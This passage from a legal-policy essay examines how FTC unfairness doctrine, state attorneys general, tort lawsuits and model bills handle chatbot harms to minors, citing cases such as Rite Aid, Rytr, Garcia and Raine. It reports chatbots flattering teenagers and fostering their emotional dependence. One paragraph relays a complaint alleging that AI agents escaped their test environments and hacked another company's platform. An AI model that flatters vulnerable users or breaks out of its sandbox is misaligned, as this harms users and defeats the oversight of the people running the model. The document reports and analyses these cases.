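A chatbot that injures 200 children may still help hundreds of thousands with homework or loneliness. The FTC has to count those benefits, along with the burdens a remedy would impose, including any reduction in innovation. The result depends heavily on which practice the agency calls unfair.

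Suppose the company could retrain the model to disagree more often. Training and testing cost $4 million a year, and the 2 million minors each lose $5 worth of enjoyment because they like the franker chatbot a little less. The change costs $14 million in total and prevents half the injuries. The company could instead exclude minors, which prevents all the injuries but takes away $100 worth of help and companionship from each minor.

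| Remedy | Yearly cost | Serious injuries prevented | Cost per injury prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | $14 million | 100 | $140,000 |
| Exclude minors | $200 million | 200 | $1 million |

Most people would probably pay $140,000 to prevent a depression that puts a child in hospital. Federal agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million. On these figures, leaving the model unchanged looks unfair. Offering the chatbot to minors at all was much less clearly unfair, even though the 200 injuries are the same.

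If the true injury rate were one in 100,000, both costs per injury would be ten times higher, and even retraining would be a close call. Nobody has measured the real rate. The $5 figure is questionable too, because it counts a teenager's enjoyment of flattery as a benefit when flattery is how the product harms them. To leave that enjoyment out, commissioners would have to judge what is good for teenagers, which arithmetic can't settle.

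### What the courts have required

The FTC can sue a company in federal court or bring the case before its own administrative judge, whose decision can be appealed to the commissioners and then to a court. The Supreme Court has said several times that judges ultimately decide what "unfair" means. Two computer security cases show how much discretion judges give the agency.

Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the payment details of more than 600,000 customers. The FTC called Wyndham's weak security unfair. Wyndham replied that the agency had never told hotels what security the law required. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, let the case proceed. It held that Wyndham was entitled to fair notice of what the statute meant, but not to a detailed set of security rules. The judges reasoned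 that a company can do the statute's cost-benefit analysis itself, and that Wyndham should have been able to guess the result after the second break-in.

A chatbot company that has published estimates of its users' emotional attachment would find it hard to claim surprise. But Wyndham knew that thieves had taken card numbers, while a company that is unsure whether its chatbot makes lonely children lonelier has much less information to use in the calculation.

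LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, had more success in challenging the FTC. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a company computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC decided that the exposure was a substantial injury even without proof that anyone had misused the data, and ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. When the Eleventh Circuit put the order on hold in 2016, its judges doubted that such intangible harm qualified as a substantial injury. They also doubted that an injury with a low probability could be "likely", however severe. The doubt about probability matters most before a product's release, when the FTC can't yet point to injured children.

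In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit struck down the order without settling those questions. The court objected that the order told LabMD to overhaul its security but didn't identify any specific act to stop, so no judge could tell whether the company had obeyed. By the same reasoning, an order to take "reasonable measures against emotional dependence" might fail. An order to keep the chatbot's memory off for minors and stop it from telling them that nobody else can be trusted would be much more likely to survive review. The FTC can therefore start a case without a list of prohibited acts, but it may need to include one in its final order.

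The court also said that the FTC must base its standard of unfairness on a well-established policy from the Constitution, a statute or the common law, which judges have built up through their decisions. It assumed that negligence, the common law of carelessness, was enough in LabMD's case. The policy requirement fits awkwardly with the 1994 amendment, which stops the FTC from relying mainly on public policy. Together, the requirement and the amendment would make the agency show both a measurable injury and an older legal source for calling it wrong.

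Even when the FTC wins, it usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice. Since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), it also can't recover consumers' money through its main route to federal court. It typically gets an order that binds one company, with penalties if the company later disobeys.

### Rite Aid: unfair use of AI

In December 2023 the FTC applied the unfairness test to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of facial recognition. According to the FTC (2023), the company did not take reasonable steps to deal with false matches. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid's system compared shoppers with a database of people the company suspected of crimes. Many of the database's images were poor-quality shots from security cameras or employees' phones. When the software reported a match, employees might follow the customer around the store, search them or call the police.

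The software produced thousands of false matches. CBS News reported that in one five-day period it generated more than 900 alerts, all for the same person, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match, and her mother said she missed work because the girl was so upset.

The FTC accused Rite Aid of failing to ask its suppliers about accuracy, test the system before use, keep out poor photographs or track errors. The technology was also more likely to produce false matches in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas. Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Tough Line in First AI Discrimination Case Under Section 5* (2024) describes the case as the first in which the agency called discriminatory use of AI unfair. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the photographs and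 any algorithms built from them. The commissioners approved the case 3 to 0.

The case fits the test well. Customers couldn't avoid a system that Rite Aid hadn't told them about, and testing would have been fairly cheap. The FTC counted humiliation among the harms, but it could also point to searches, calls to the police and a mother's lost day of work. The 15-year-old's parents can't point to anything as concrete. Rite Aid never had to answer the charges at trial. It welcomed the settlement but said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations and had used the technology in only a limited number of stores, according to Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023).

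### Rytr: one product, two answers

Rytr was a small company selling an AI writing assistant with 43 functions, one of which wrote customer reviews. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, issued in September 2024, when a user typed little more than "dog shampoo", the tool produced an enthusiastic review written as if by a dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat, details the user had not supplied. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and one had generated over 83,000 for moving and packing services.

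Applying the unfairness test, three of the five commissioners reasoned that fake reviews injure both shoppers, who waste money on worse products, and honest businesses, which lose sales. They said shoppers can't avoid the injury because the reviews look real, and that a service that invents unlimited reviews has no legitimate benefit to weigh against it. They also accused Rytr of giving its users the means to deceive others. Rytr settled by agreeing not to sell any review-writing service, and the FTC made the order final that December.

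The other two commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, dissented. Holyoak's opinion, printed in the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), first disputed the injury, arguing that the majority hadn't identified a single Rytr review that anyone had posted. She also saw benefits, since someone who had used the shampoo might read the draft, remember that their dog was in fact shedding more, and correct it into a more useful review than they would have written alone. Ferguson, writing about the deception charge, argued that the majority's theory would also condemn pencils and word processors, since people can use those to write lies.

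Consumer groups sided with the majority. Truth in Advertising (2024) stressed that users could get a detailed review without entering anything about their own experience. Consumer Reports (2024) argued that fake reviews persist because companies that tolerate or assist them face too few consequences.

In December 2025 the FTC cancelled the order with Rytr's consent. By then Ferguson was chairman, and he and Mark Meador were the only commissioners. They acted under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which told the agency to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they concluded that the original complaint had not shown that injury was likely or that any injury outweighed the benefits, and that the order therefore protected nobody.

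Holyoak was right that the FTC had not shown that any of the reviews were published, which looks like a serious gap in a case about injury to readers. But it is hard to believe that someone generated 83,000 reviews of moving companies as drafts for personal reflection, and the statute covers likely injuries as well as actual ones. A narrower order might have kept the drafting tool available but limited bulk generation or required users to enter their own facts.

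Neither the facts about Rytr nor the statute changed between the two decisions. Under the three-part test, the commissioners argued about injury and benefits, which is better than arguing about immorality, but they still disagreed, and no court resolved the dispute. Holyoak had warned that the FTC can use settlements to advance theories that judges would reject, while other companies change their behaviour for fear of being next. Courts were supposed to give "unfair" its meaning, but they have hardly begun to do so for AI. TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter from a technology policy group, counts thirteen AI consumer protection cases on the FTC's website and finds no apparent decision on the merits in any of them.

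### Chatbots and the states' own laws

The FTC has been cautious about chatbots. In January 2025 it announced that it had referred to the Justice Department a complaint about the risks of Snap's My AI chatbot to young users, but it didn't publish the complaint, and Ferguson dissented. That September it ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for effects on children. It does not appear to have brought an unfairness case against a chatbot company over harm to young users in 2026. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the policy statement on AI accuracy the FTC proposed that July relied on deception.

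State attorneys general have been more active. In October 2026 eight of them sued OpenAI, seeking penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Phillips (2026) reports in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* that the suits rely on state consumer protection laws and accuse the company of harming children and deceiving adults.

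Every state has a consumer protection law, and many copy the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The 1994 amendment limits only the FTC, so states are free to use a broader test. Courts in Illinois, Massachusetts and Connecticut, for example, have kept versions of the 1964 factors. An attorney general in one of these states could argue, without first working out a cost per injury, that cultivating a lonely child's dependence is unethical or oppressive. This would make it easier to include the 15-year-old who has no diagnosis.

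It would also make the result harder to predict. Sawchak (2012) complains that judges applying North Carolina's law use a list of adjectives and usually can't explain why a practice does or doesn't fit them. He wants the state to adopt the federal question of whether people could reasonably have avoided the injury. That would make the law more predictable, but for chatbots it would bring back the argument about whether a dependent teenager could simply have closed the app.

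Attorneys general can often avoid these difficulties by alleging deception. Beales describes deception as a shortcut, because a misleading claim that matters to consumers almost never has benefits worth weighing. The main charge in the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* concerns what OpenAI told people about ChatGPT's safety. But a company can answer a deception claim by changing its advertising. If the 15-year-old's chatbot came with an honest warning that it tends to agree with everyone, the deception claim would be weaker, but the chatbot would behave the same way.

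State laws also tend to allow penalties for a first violation, which the FTC usually cannot seek. Kentucky's attorney general, for instance, is seeking $2,000 per wilful violation from Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026).

### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, before most of these suits, 42 attorneys general wrote to thirteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI's owner. They demanded action on "sycophantic and delusional outputs", which they linked to several deaths and classed as "dark patterns". They defined sycophancy to include validating doubts, fuelling anger and reinforcing negative emotions (Attorneys General, 2025). That definition fits the 15-year-old's chatbot better than California's ban on excessive flattery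 does.

Their definition of a delusional output is much looser. It covers any output that is false, likely to mislead the user, or "anthropomorphic" (humanlike). Read literally, it would include a wrong train time from a chatbot.

"Dark pattern" is a useful label for an attorney general because it already appears in several state privacy laws besides California's. Under those laws, consent that a company obtains through a dark pattern generally doesn't count, but a sad teenager isn't being asked to consent to anything. To support the label, the attorneys general cited DarkBench, a research test of manipulative behaviour in language models, but no statute or court decision. They were proposing to extend the term, and a judge wouldn't have to accept the extension.

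The attorneys general asked each company to commit by January 16, 2026 to sixteen safeguards. These included testing for sycophancy before release, permanent on-screen warnings, outside audits and keeping decisions about safety separate from decisions about revenue. They also wanted companies to recall any model whose dangerous outputs they couldn't stop. Existing law explicitly requires few of these measures, so the attorneys general wrote that failing to add safeguards "may violate" their laws.

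A letter like this has no legal force, so ignoring it is not itself a violation. It is neither a rule put out for public comment nor an accusation that a company can contest in court. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), a law firm's note on the letter, nevertheless treats it as a warning of possible liability under existing state law. Companies have reason to do the same. Where penalties depend on a wilful violation, an attorney general can use the letter to show that a company knew about the risk and carried on, much as the second break-in counted against Wyndham.

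The letter has also influenced other decision-makers. California's legislative staff quoted it in their analysis of SB 1119. One signatory, Colorado's Phil Weiser, later proposed chatbot rules. Another, Florida's James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI. *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026) suggests the case could serve as a model for other plaintiffs.

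## The case for letting courts decide

An attorney general's warning letter matters mainly because a lawsuit may follow. Families can also sue, without an official's permission, under tort law. This mostly judge-made law makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. Nobody has to list the harm beforehand. A judge, usually with a jury, decides whether the company should pay for an injury that has already happened.

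### Careless companies and defective products

Most lawsuits over chatbots include a negligence claim. The plaintiff must prove that the company owed the user reasonable care (duty), that it failed to take that care (breach), that this failure led to the injury (causation), and that the injury is of a kind the law compensates (damage).

Breach depends on what a precaution would have cost and what it would have prevented. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand gave a formula under which leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden is less than the probability of the injury multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a check on long conversations would cost a chatbot company $3 million a year and prevent 50 serious depressions among its teenage users. If each depression costs a family $100,000, the check saves $5 million, so leaving it out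 is careless. Jurors rarely see the formula. The judge asks them what a reasonably careful company would have done, and the lawyers argue about the same quantities in plainer words.

Product liability concerns the product more than the company's conduct, so even a careful company can lose. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction loader, California's Supreme Court set out two ways to prove that a design is defective. Plaintiffs can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Plaintiffs can also claim that the company failed to warn users adequately about a risk it knew or could have known about.

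### The 15-year-old as a plaintiff

If the distressed teenager's parents sued over the chatbot's design, they would first have to show that the chatbot is a product. Judges developed product liability rules for things like cars and ladders, and have been reluctant to apply them to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable after errors in its mushroom guide led to the poisoning of two readers.

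A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction for chatbots in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). She treated the Character.AI app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The parents' lawyers would therefore focus less on the reply that nobody at school could be trusted than on the design choices behind it, such as training that rewarded agreement, a memory that carried the teenager's grievances from one night to the next, and the lack of any limit on long sessions. The company would answer that these are still complaints about what the chatbot said. That objection would have some merit, because sycophancy is a design flaw that reaches users only through the chatbot's words.

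The parents could probably prove a defect more easily by weighing the design's risks against its benefits than by relying on consumer expectations, because many people expect a chatbot to be agreeable. They could point to a safer design, since OpenAI's retraining of ChatGPT on emotional reliance suggests that a franker chatbot was feasible. If the operator of the teenager's chatbot later made a similar change, a California court could admit the change as evidence of a defective design, but not of negligence. Federal courts generally exclude such evidence for both purposes to avoid discouraging repairs.

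Causation would be harder to prove, because the teenager had already fallen out with friends before opening the app. California law would require the parents to show that the chatbot was a substantial cause, though not the only one. The transcript would help, since the parents could compare its dates with those of the friends' unanswered messages.

The parents' claim would most likely fail because nothing a court can compensate has happened yet. Product liability mainly covers physical injury and damaged property, and courts have long been wary of awarding money for distress alone. A diagnosis of depression or a suicide attempt would strengthen the case.

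Mathias Habib, also 15, died by suicide after several conversations with ChatGPT over three months. His family sued OpenAI in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents the family, alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical discussions that convinced him life was suffering. It also says that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported in December that, according to his father, the words "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

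These are one side's allegations. If they are accurate, it is hard to think of a list of banned outputs that would have covered most of those conversations, because a teenager discussing Aristotle with a chatbot appears to be learning.

### What a trial can do

The best argument for courts is that jurors look at what happened to one person, even if it was so unusual that no legislator anticipated it. Legislators have to imagine in advance how chatbots might hurt people, and they tend to imagine flirting and encouragement of self-harm.

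A lawsuit also forces both sides to produce evidence. Seven suits filed in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). OpenAI could deny this in a letter during a rulemaking, but in court it may have to hand over any such warnings, and its employees may have to answer questions about them under oath. The families have to hand over records too, including medical histories and messages that might point to other causes. An official can demand documents from a company, but usually nobody tests the official's own theory in the same way.

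Judges can also extend old rules to new products without waiting for a statute. Carmakers once escaped many negligence claims because drivers bought from dealers and had no contract with the manufacturer. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a case about a collapsed wheel, New York's highest court held that the manufacturer owed a duty of care to the people it could expect to use the car. A teenager who uses one company's model through another company's app is in a rather similar position, and a court could apply the reasoning in *MacPherson* to the model's developer.

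Finally, no official has to approve a product in advance. A small company can release a tutoring chatbot and will owe nothing if it harms nobody. A licensing system would delay harmless products along with dangerous ones.

Courts can sometimes act before an injury is complete. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before. A San Francisco judge ordered that the account stay blocked and that OpenAI give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The woman's lawyer said the order took less than one business day. It was easy to write because it concerned one man's account, but an order to make a chatbot less agreeable to lonely children would take much more evidence.

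### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, began using Character.AI soon after he turned 14 in April 2023, and died by suicide the following February. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. According to The Dispatch, her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and deceptive and unfair trade practices.

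On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", and she wasn't yet willing to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Futurism reported. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death.

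No jury will decide either point, because Google and Character.AI settled in January 2026. By February, Character.AI had banned minors from its chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). The lawsuits probably contributed to the ban, though politicians and the press were also pressing the company at the time.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their claims include wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They argue under the consumer expectations test that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026).

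Their case is now one of many. In February 2026 a judge approved a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). At the start of December the families still did not know whether OpenAI is legally responsible.

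Some of these plaintiffs also rely on legislatures. Four of the eight cases described in the petition include claims of negligence per se, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Under that doctrine, a plaintiff uses the defendant's breach of a safety statute as proof, or at least strong evidence, of carelessness. A jury has less to decide when the statute describes the harm more precisely.

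Eric Goldman, a law professor who follows internet litigation, doubts that these lawsuits will end well. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he predicted that Conway's ruling would lead plaintiffs' lawyers to bring more cases, and it did. He thought early wins might give families false hope, or that the suits might eventually "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Without a verdict, it is too early to say much about either outcome, although a company with over a billion weekly users doesn't appear close to collapse.

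### When a state sues

In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, became the first to sue Character.AI on behalf of a state. He accuses the company and its founders of marketing a dangerous chatbot as harmless entertainment. According to Bloomberg Government, he is suing under privacy law and the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and alleges that the app exposed children to sexual conduct, exploitation and substance abuse. Garcia's settlement of her own claims that month could not resolve Kentucky's.

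A state's case differs from a family's in what the plaintiff must prove and what a court can order.

| | Family | Attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Usual legal basis | Negligence and product liability | Consumer protection law |
| What the plaintiff must show | The product injured this person | The company's practice was deceptive or unfair |
| What the court can award | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages | Penalties, orders to change the practice, sometimes refunds |
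| Who can agree to settle | The family | The attorney general |

The difference in proof matters most for the 15-year-old without a diagnosis. Parents have to show that the chatbot caused their child's injury. An attorney general can present the same conversations as one example of a practice that misled thousands of families, and may never have to prove what would have happened to any one child without the chatbot. But the judge would then decide whether the company acted deceptively, and might not say whether dependence itself is a harm.

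Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. He has accused OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In a separate private suit over the same shooting, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A private plaintiff has to overcome that argument about duty, while a state that alleges deception can focus on what OpenAI told the public about safety.

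Uthmeier has since asked for a new statute with heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, as Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reported. This suggests he doesn't expect existing law to do everything he wants. His request also fits Calvert's view that Florida's suit signals to lawmakers which chatbot problems might deserve a statute, and a complaint can give them a starting point for a bill even if the state loses.

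### Other causes, quiet settlements and different states

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions, for instance when the defendant caused the mental state that led to the suicide. It is therefore not enough for plaintiffs to show that a chatbot said terrible things to someone who later died.

According to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, OpenAI pointed out in its answer to the Raine family that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. A jury could conclude that the safeguard worked, or that the system had detected more than 100 times that a child was in danger and had continued the conversation.

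Arguing in court about what caused a teenager's harm can expose the family's private life. Before a round of trials against social media companies in California, the two sides disputed whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). The 15-year-old's parents might prefer to drop a good claim rather than have a company's lawyers ask their child about life at home. In one respect they have better evidence than the social media plaintiffs, because a chatbot log records both sides of every exchange, and few earlier product cases have had so complete a record.

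Settlements are a more serious problem for anyone who wants courts to define harm. Garcia was entitled to settle, but the public got only a single trial judge's preliminary order, which no other court has to follow. The law firm Winston & Strawn's note *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* describes decisions on that question as only starting to "trickle in". A company can keep such decisions rare by settling the cases it expects to lose and fighting the weaker ones to judgment. A settlement does make a dangerous design expensive, as defenders of lawsuits point out, but other companies can't tell from a confidential payment which part of the design was at fault.

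Different courts may also answer the same question differently. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 filed separately, although they share lawyers and their complaints have long passages in common (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Together with Florida's suit, they put many of the same claims before nine state courts. If judges in Idaho and Iowa disagree on those claims, OpenAI will have to run different versions of ChatGPT or follow the stricter ruling everywhere.

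Two courts in the same city could reach different conclusions about the same ChatGPT conversations. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long use of ChatGPT. A state case in San Francisco concerns ChatGPT's part in the killing, and a federal case there concerns its part in his suicide. In April 2026 the judge in the federal case refused to pause it for the state case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

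Some variation between states is useful, since other judges and legislators can compare the results. But a parent in Idaho might wonder why a chatbot's behaviour counts as a harm in Iowa and not in Idaho.

### Harms nobody could pay for

Lawsuits deter a company only up to the amount it can lose. If a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected cost is about $100 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for $1 billion a year would prevent far more harm than it cost, but the shareholders would lose money by paying for it.

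The legal economist Steven Shavell gave the general form of this argument in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He thought liability works better when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, and regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit. AI developers fit both descriptions, because they know far more about their models than outsiders do and the worst outcomes would bankrupt them.

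Abiri (2025) argues in *Generative AI as Digital Media* that regulation based on measurable risks is good at preventing crises in areas such as national security and public health, but poor at making AI a trustworthy source of information. To make it more trustworthy, he considers, among other things, changing the laws that shield online platforms from liability, so that companies have more reason to reduce harmful content. On that view, lawsuits would be better suited to cases where a chatbot distorts a teenager's picture of the world than to cases where one helps to build a weapon.

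Gabriel Weil, a law professor, defends relying on lawsuits even for catastrophes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters. If there were a thousand such near misses for every $10 trillion catastrophe, the damages for each would be $10 billion, which the hypothetical developer could pay. But a jury has no good way to estimate how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. Existing law is also an obstacle, because punitive damages usually require something worse than carelessness, and the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation.

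Four non-profit groups have asked a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform, and OpenAI didn't find out for days. The groups want the court to act on incidents like this before a worse one happens.

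If the groups succeed, it will be harder to say that courts always act too late. But private plaintiffs under this California law must show that they themselves lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it diverted staff time to deal with the practice. The groups would also need to propose an order specific enough for a judge to enforce. The FTC lost to LabMD because its order was not.

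The timing problem is built into most other lawsuits. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, where early action can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Relying on compensation more or less means waiting, since courts award it after someone has been harmed.

### Statutes that give courts part of the job

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has published two model bills for state legislatures. In the first, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, legislators define what counts as a catastrophe and courts make developers pay for the damage. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer is strictly liable, so victims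 don't have to prove carelessness or a defect, and the developer can't argue in its defense that the model acted on its own.

Unlike California's SB 53, the bill counts deaths from separate incidents together if they occur within twelve months and involve any of one developer's models. A hundred suicides could therefore meet its threshold if the plaintiffs proved that the developer's models caused them. That would be very hard to prove, since each death would raise the same dispute about causes as the Raine case. If there were only 60 deaths, too few to meet the threshold, a family who lost a child would have to rely on ordinary tort law, which the bill leaves in place.

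The bill also does not require developers to carry insurance or set money aside, so although strict liability makes it easier to win a $10 trillion judgment, it does not make it easier to collect the money.

The institute's other bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would do more for the 15-year-old. It defines the most capable models as products and treats their harmful outputs as part of the product, so a court wouldn't have to separate design from expression as Conway did. However, a statute can't remove a free speech defence. Courts would still decide whether a model was defective, but they would have to consider whether people could realistically control it, whether the developer had reasonable safety measures, and how well the developer had tested the model before release. The tests include the risk of "severe psychological harm".

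The bill would also require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a company couldn't produce the relevant records, the court could assume that they would have counted against it. A developer that never tested for dependence would then have a weaker defence than one that tested and found a modest problem, as it should. Following a regulation or an industry standard wouldn't by itself protect a company, so juries could hold it to a higher standard than any official had set.

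Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, by contrast, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic had circulated the draft confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on October 16, 2026. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

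A decent argument for involving a judge is that an official who could block a model alone might use the power against a company that had annoyed the government, while a judge would at least ask for evidence. But if the government had to prove that harm was "imminent", a government lawyer with results as ambiguous as Anthropic's own tests for biological weapons risk would probably lose in court, despite having good grounds for precaution.

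## Industry influence and political control over the decision

An official who could block a model without going to court might use that power to punish a company for political reasons, or might treat a company leniently because its executives had funded a campaign. Companies and politicians can pressure whoever makes the decision, but they use different methods, some of which leave much better evidence than others.

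### What would prove capture

In his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because a few companies each have a lot at stake and everyone else has only a little. Suppose a chatbot rule would cost five companies $20 million a year each and would be worth $50 a year to each of 4 million families. The families would gain twice what the companies would lose. But no family will hire a lobbyist over $50, while each company could sensibly spend millions to block the rule.

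This theory makes capture easy to allege, because almost any disappointing law fits it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture should explain what the public interest required, show that policy shifted from that towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry sought the shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the industry has diluted a rule that still does some good.

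By that standard, a meeting between a lobbyist and a legislator proves very little, and so does agreement between a company and an official. For instance, Colorado's draft chatbot rules overlapped with NetChoice's proposal, but child advocates had complained about the same behaviours.

### Six similar bills

In early 2026, legislators in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho took up chatbot bills that closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* finds that the bills were easier on companies than Oregon's law in three ways. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. The bills also limited lawsuits by victims, and those with the tightest limits let only the attorney general enforce them. Finally, they applied the rules for children only when a company was fairly certain of a user's age.

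Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the company's part in writing the bills. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said that lobbyists supply entire bills and then use other groups to make the bills appear to have local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill. He said Google works with lawmakers on one provision at a time and is "consistent on what they want to see".

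Similar wording in different states' bills doesn't settle this dispute, because the shared language may have come from a company or from another legislator. According to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026), Democratic lawmakers from around the country share and adapt bill language in a private Signal group called "Frontier AI Legislators", where they also exchange information about industry lobbying.

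### What Google asked for in Hawaii

Hawaii offers better evidence because Google put its requests in writing, so readers can compare them with the law that passed. In testimony dated February 10, Google supported the bill, SB 3001, as a "responsibility floor" for the industry and attached a list of amendments. That testimony appears in a collection that opens with Hawaii's *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). More groups made requests in March, in testimony filed alongside that of the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026). The governor signed the final text, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), on July 14.

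| Request | Who made it | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Remind children every three hours, not every hour, that they are talking to an AI | Google | Hourly, unless a notice stays on screen |
| Cover only people with accounts | Google | Covers only people with accounts |
| Remove a clause that Google read as allowing private lawsuits | Google | No private lawsuits under the act |
| Leave out AI built into products such as Google Maps | Google | Covers only AI designed to simulate a relationship |
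| Allow a year to prepare | Google | In force at once |
| Drop limits on targeted advertising | TechNet and NetChoice | No such limits |
| Drop the ban on simulating emotional dependence | Attorney general's office | No such ban |
| Let families sue | Transparency Coalition and Young People's Alliance | Refused |

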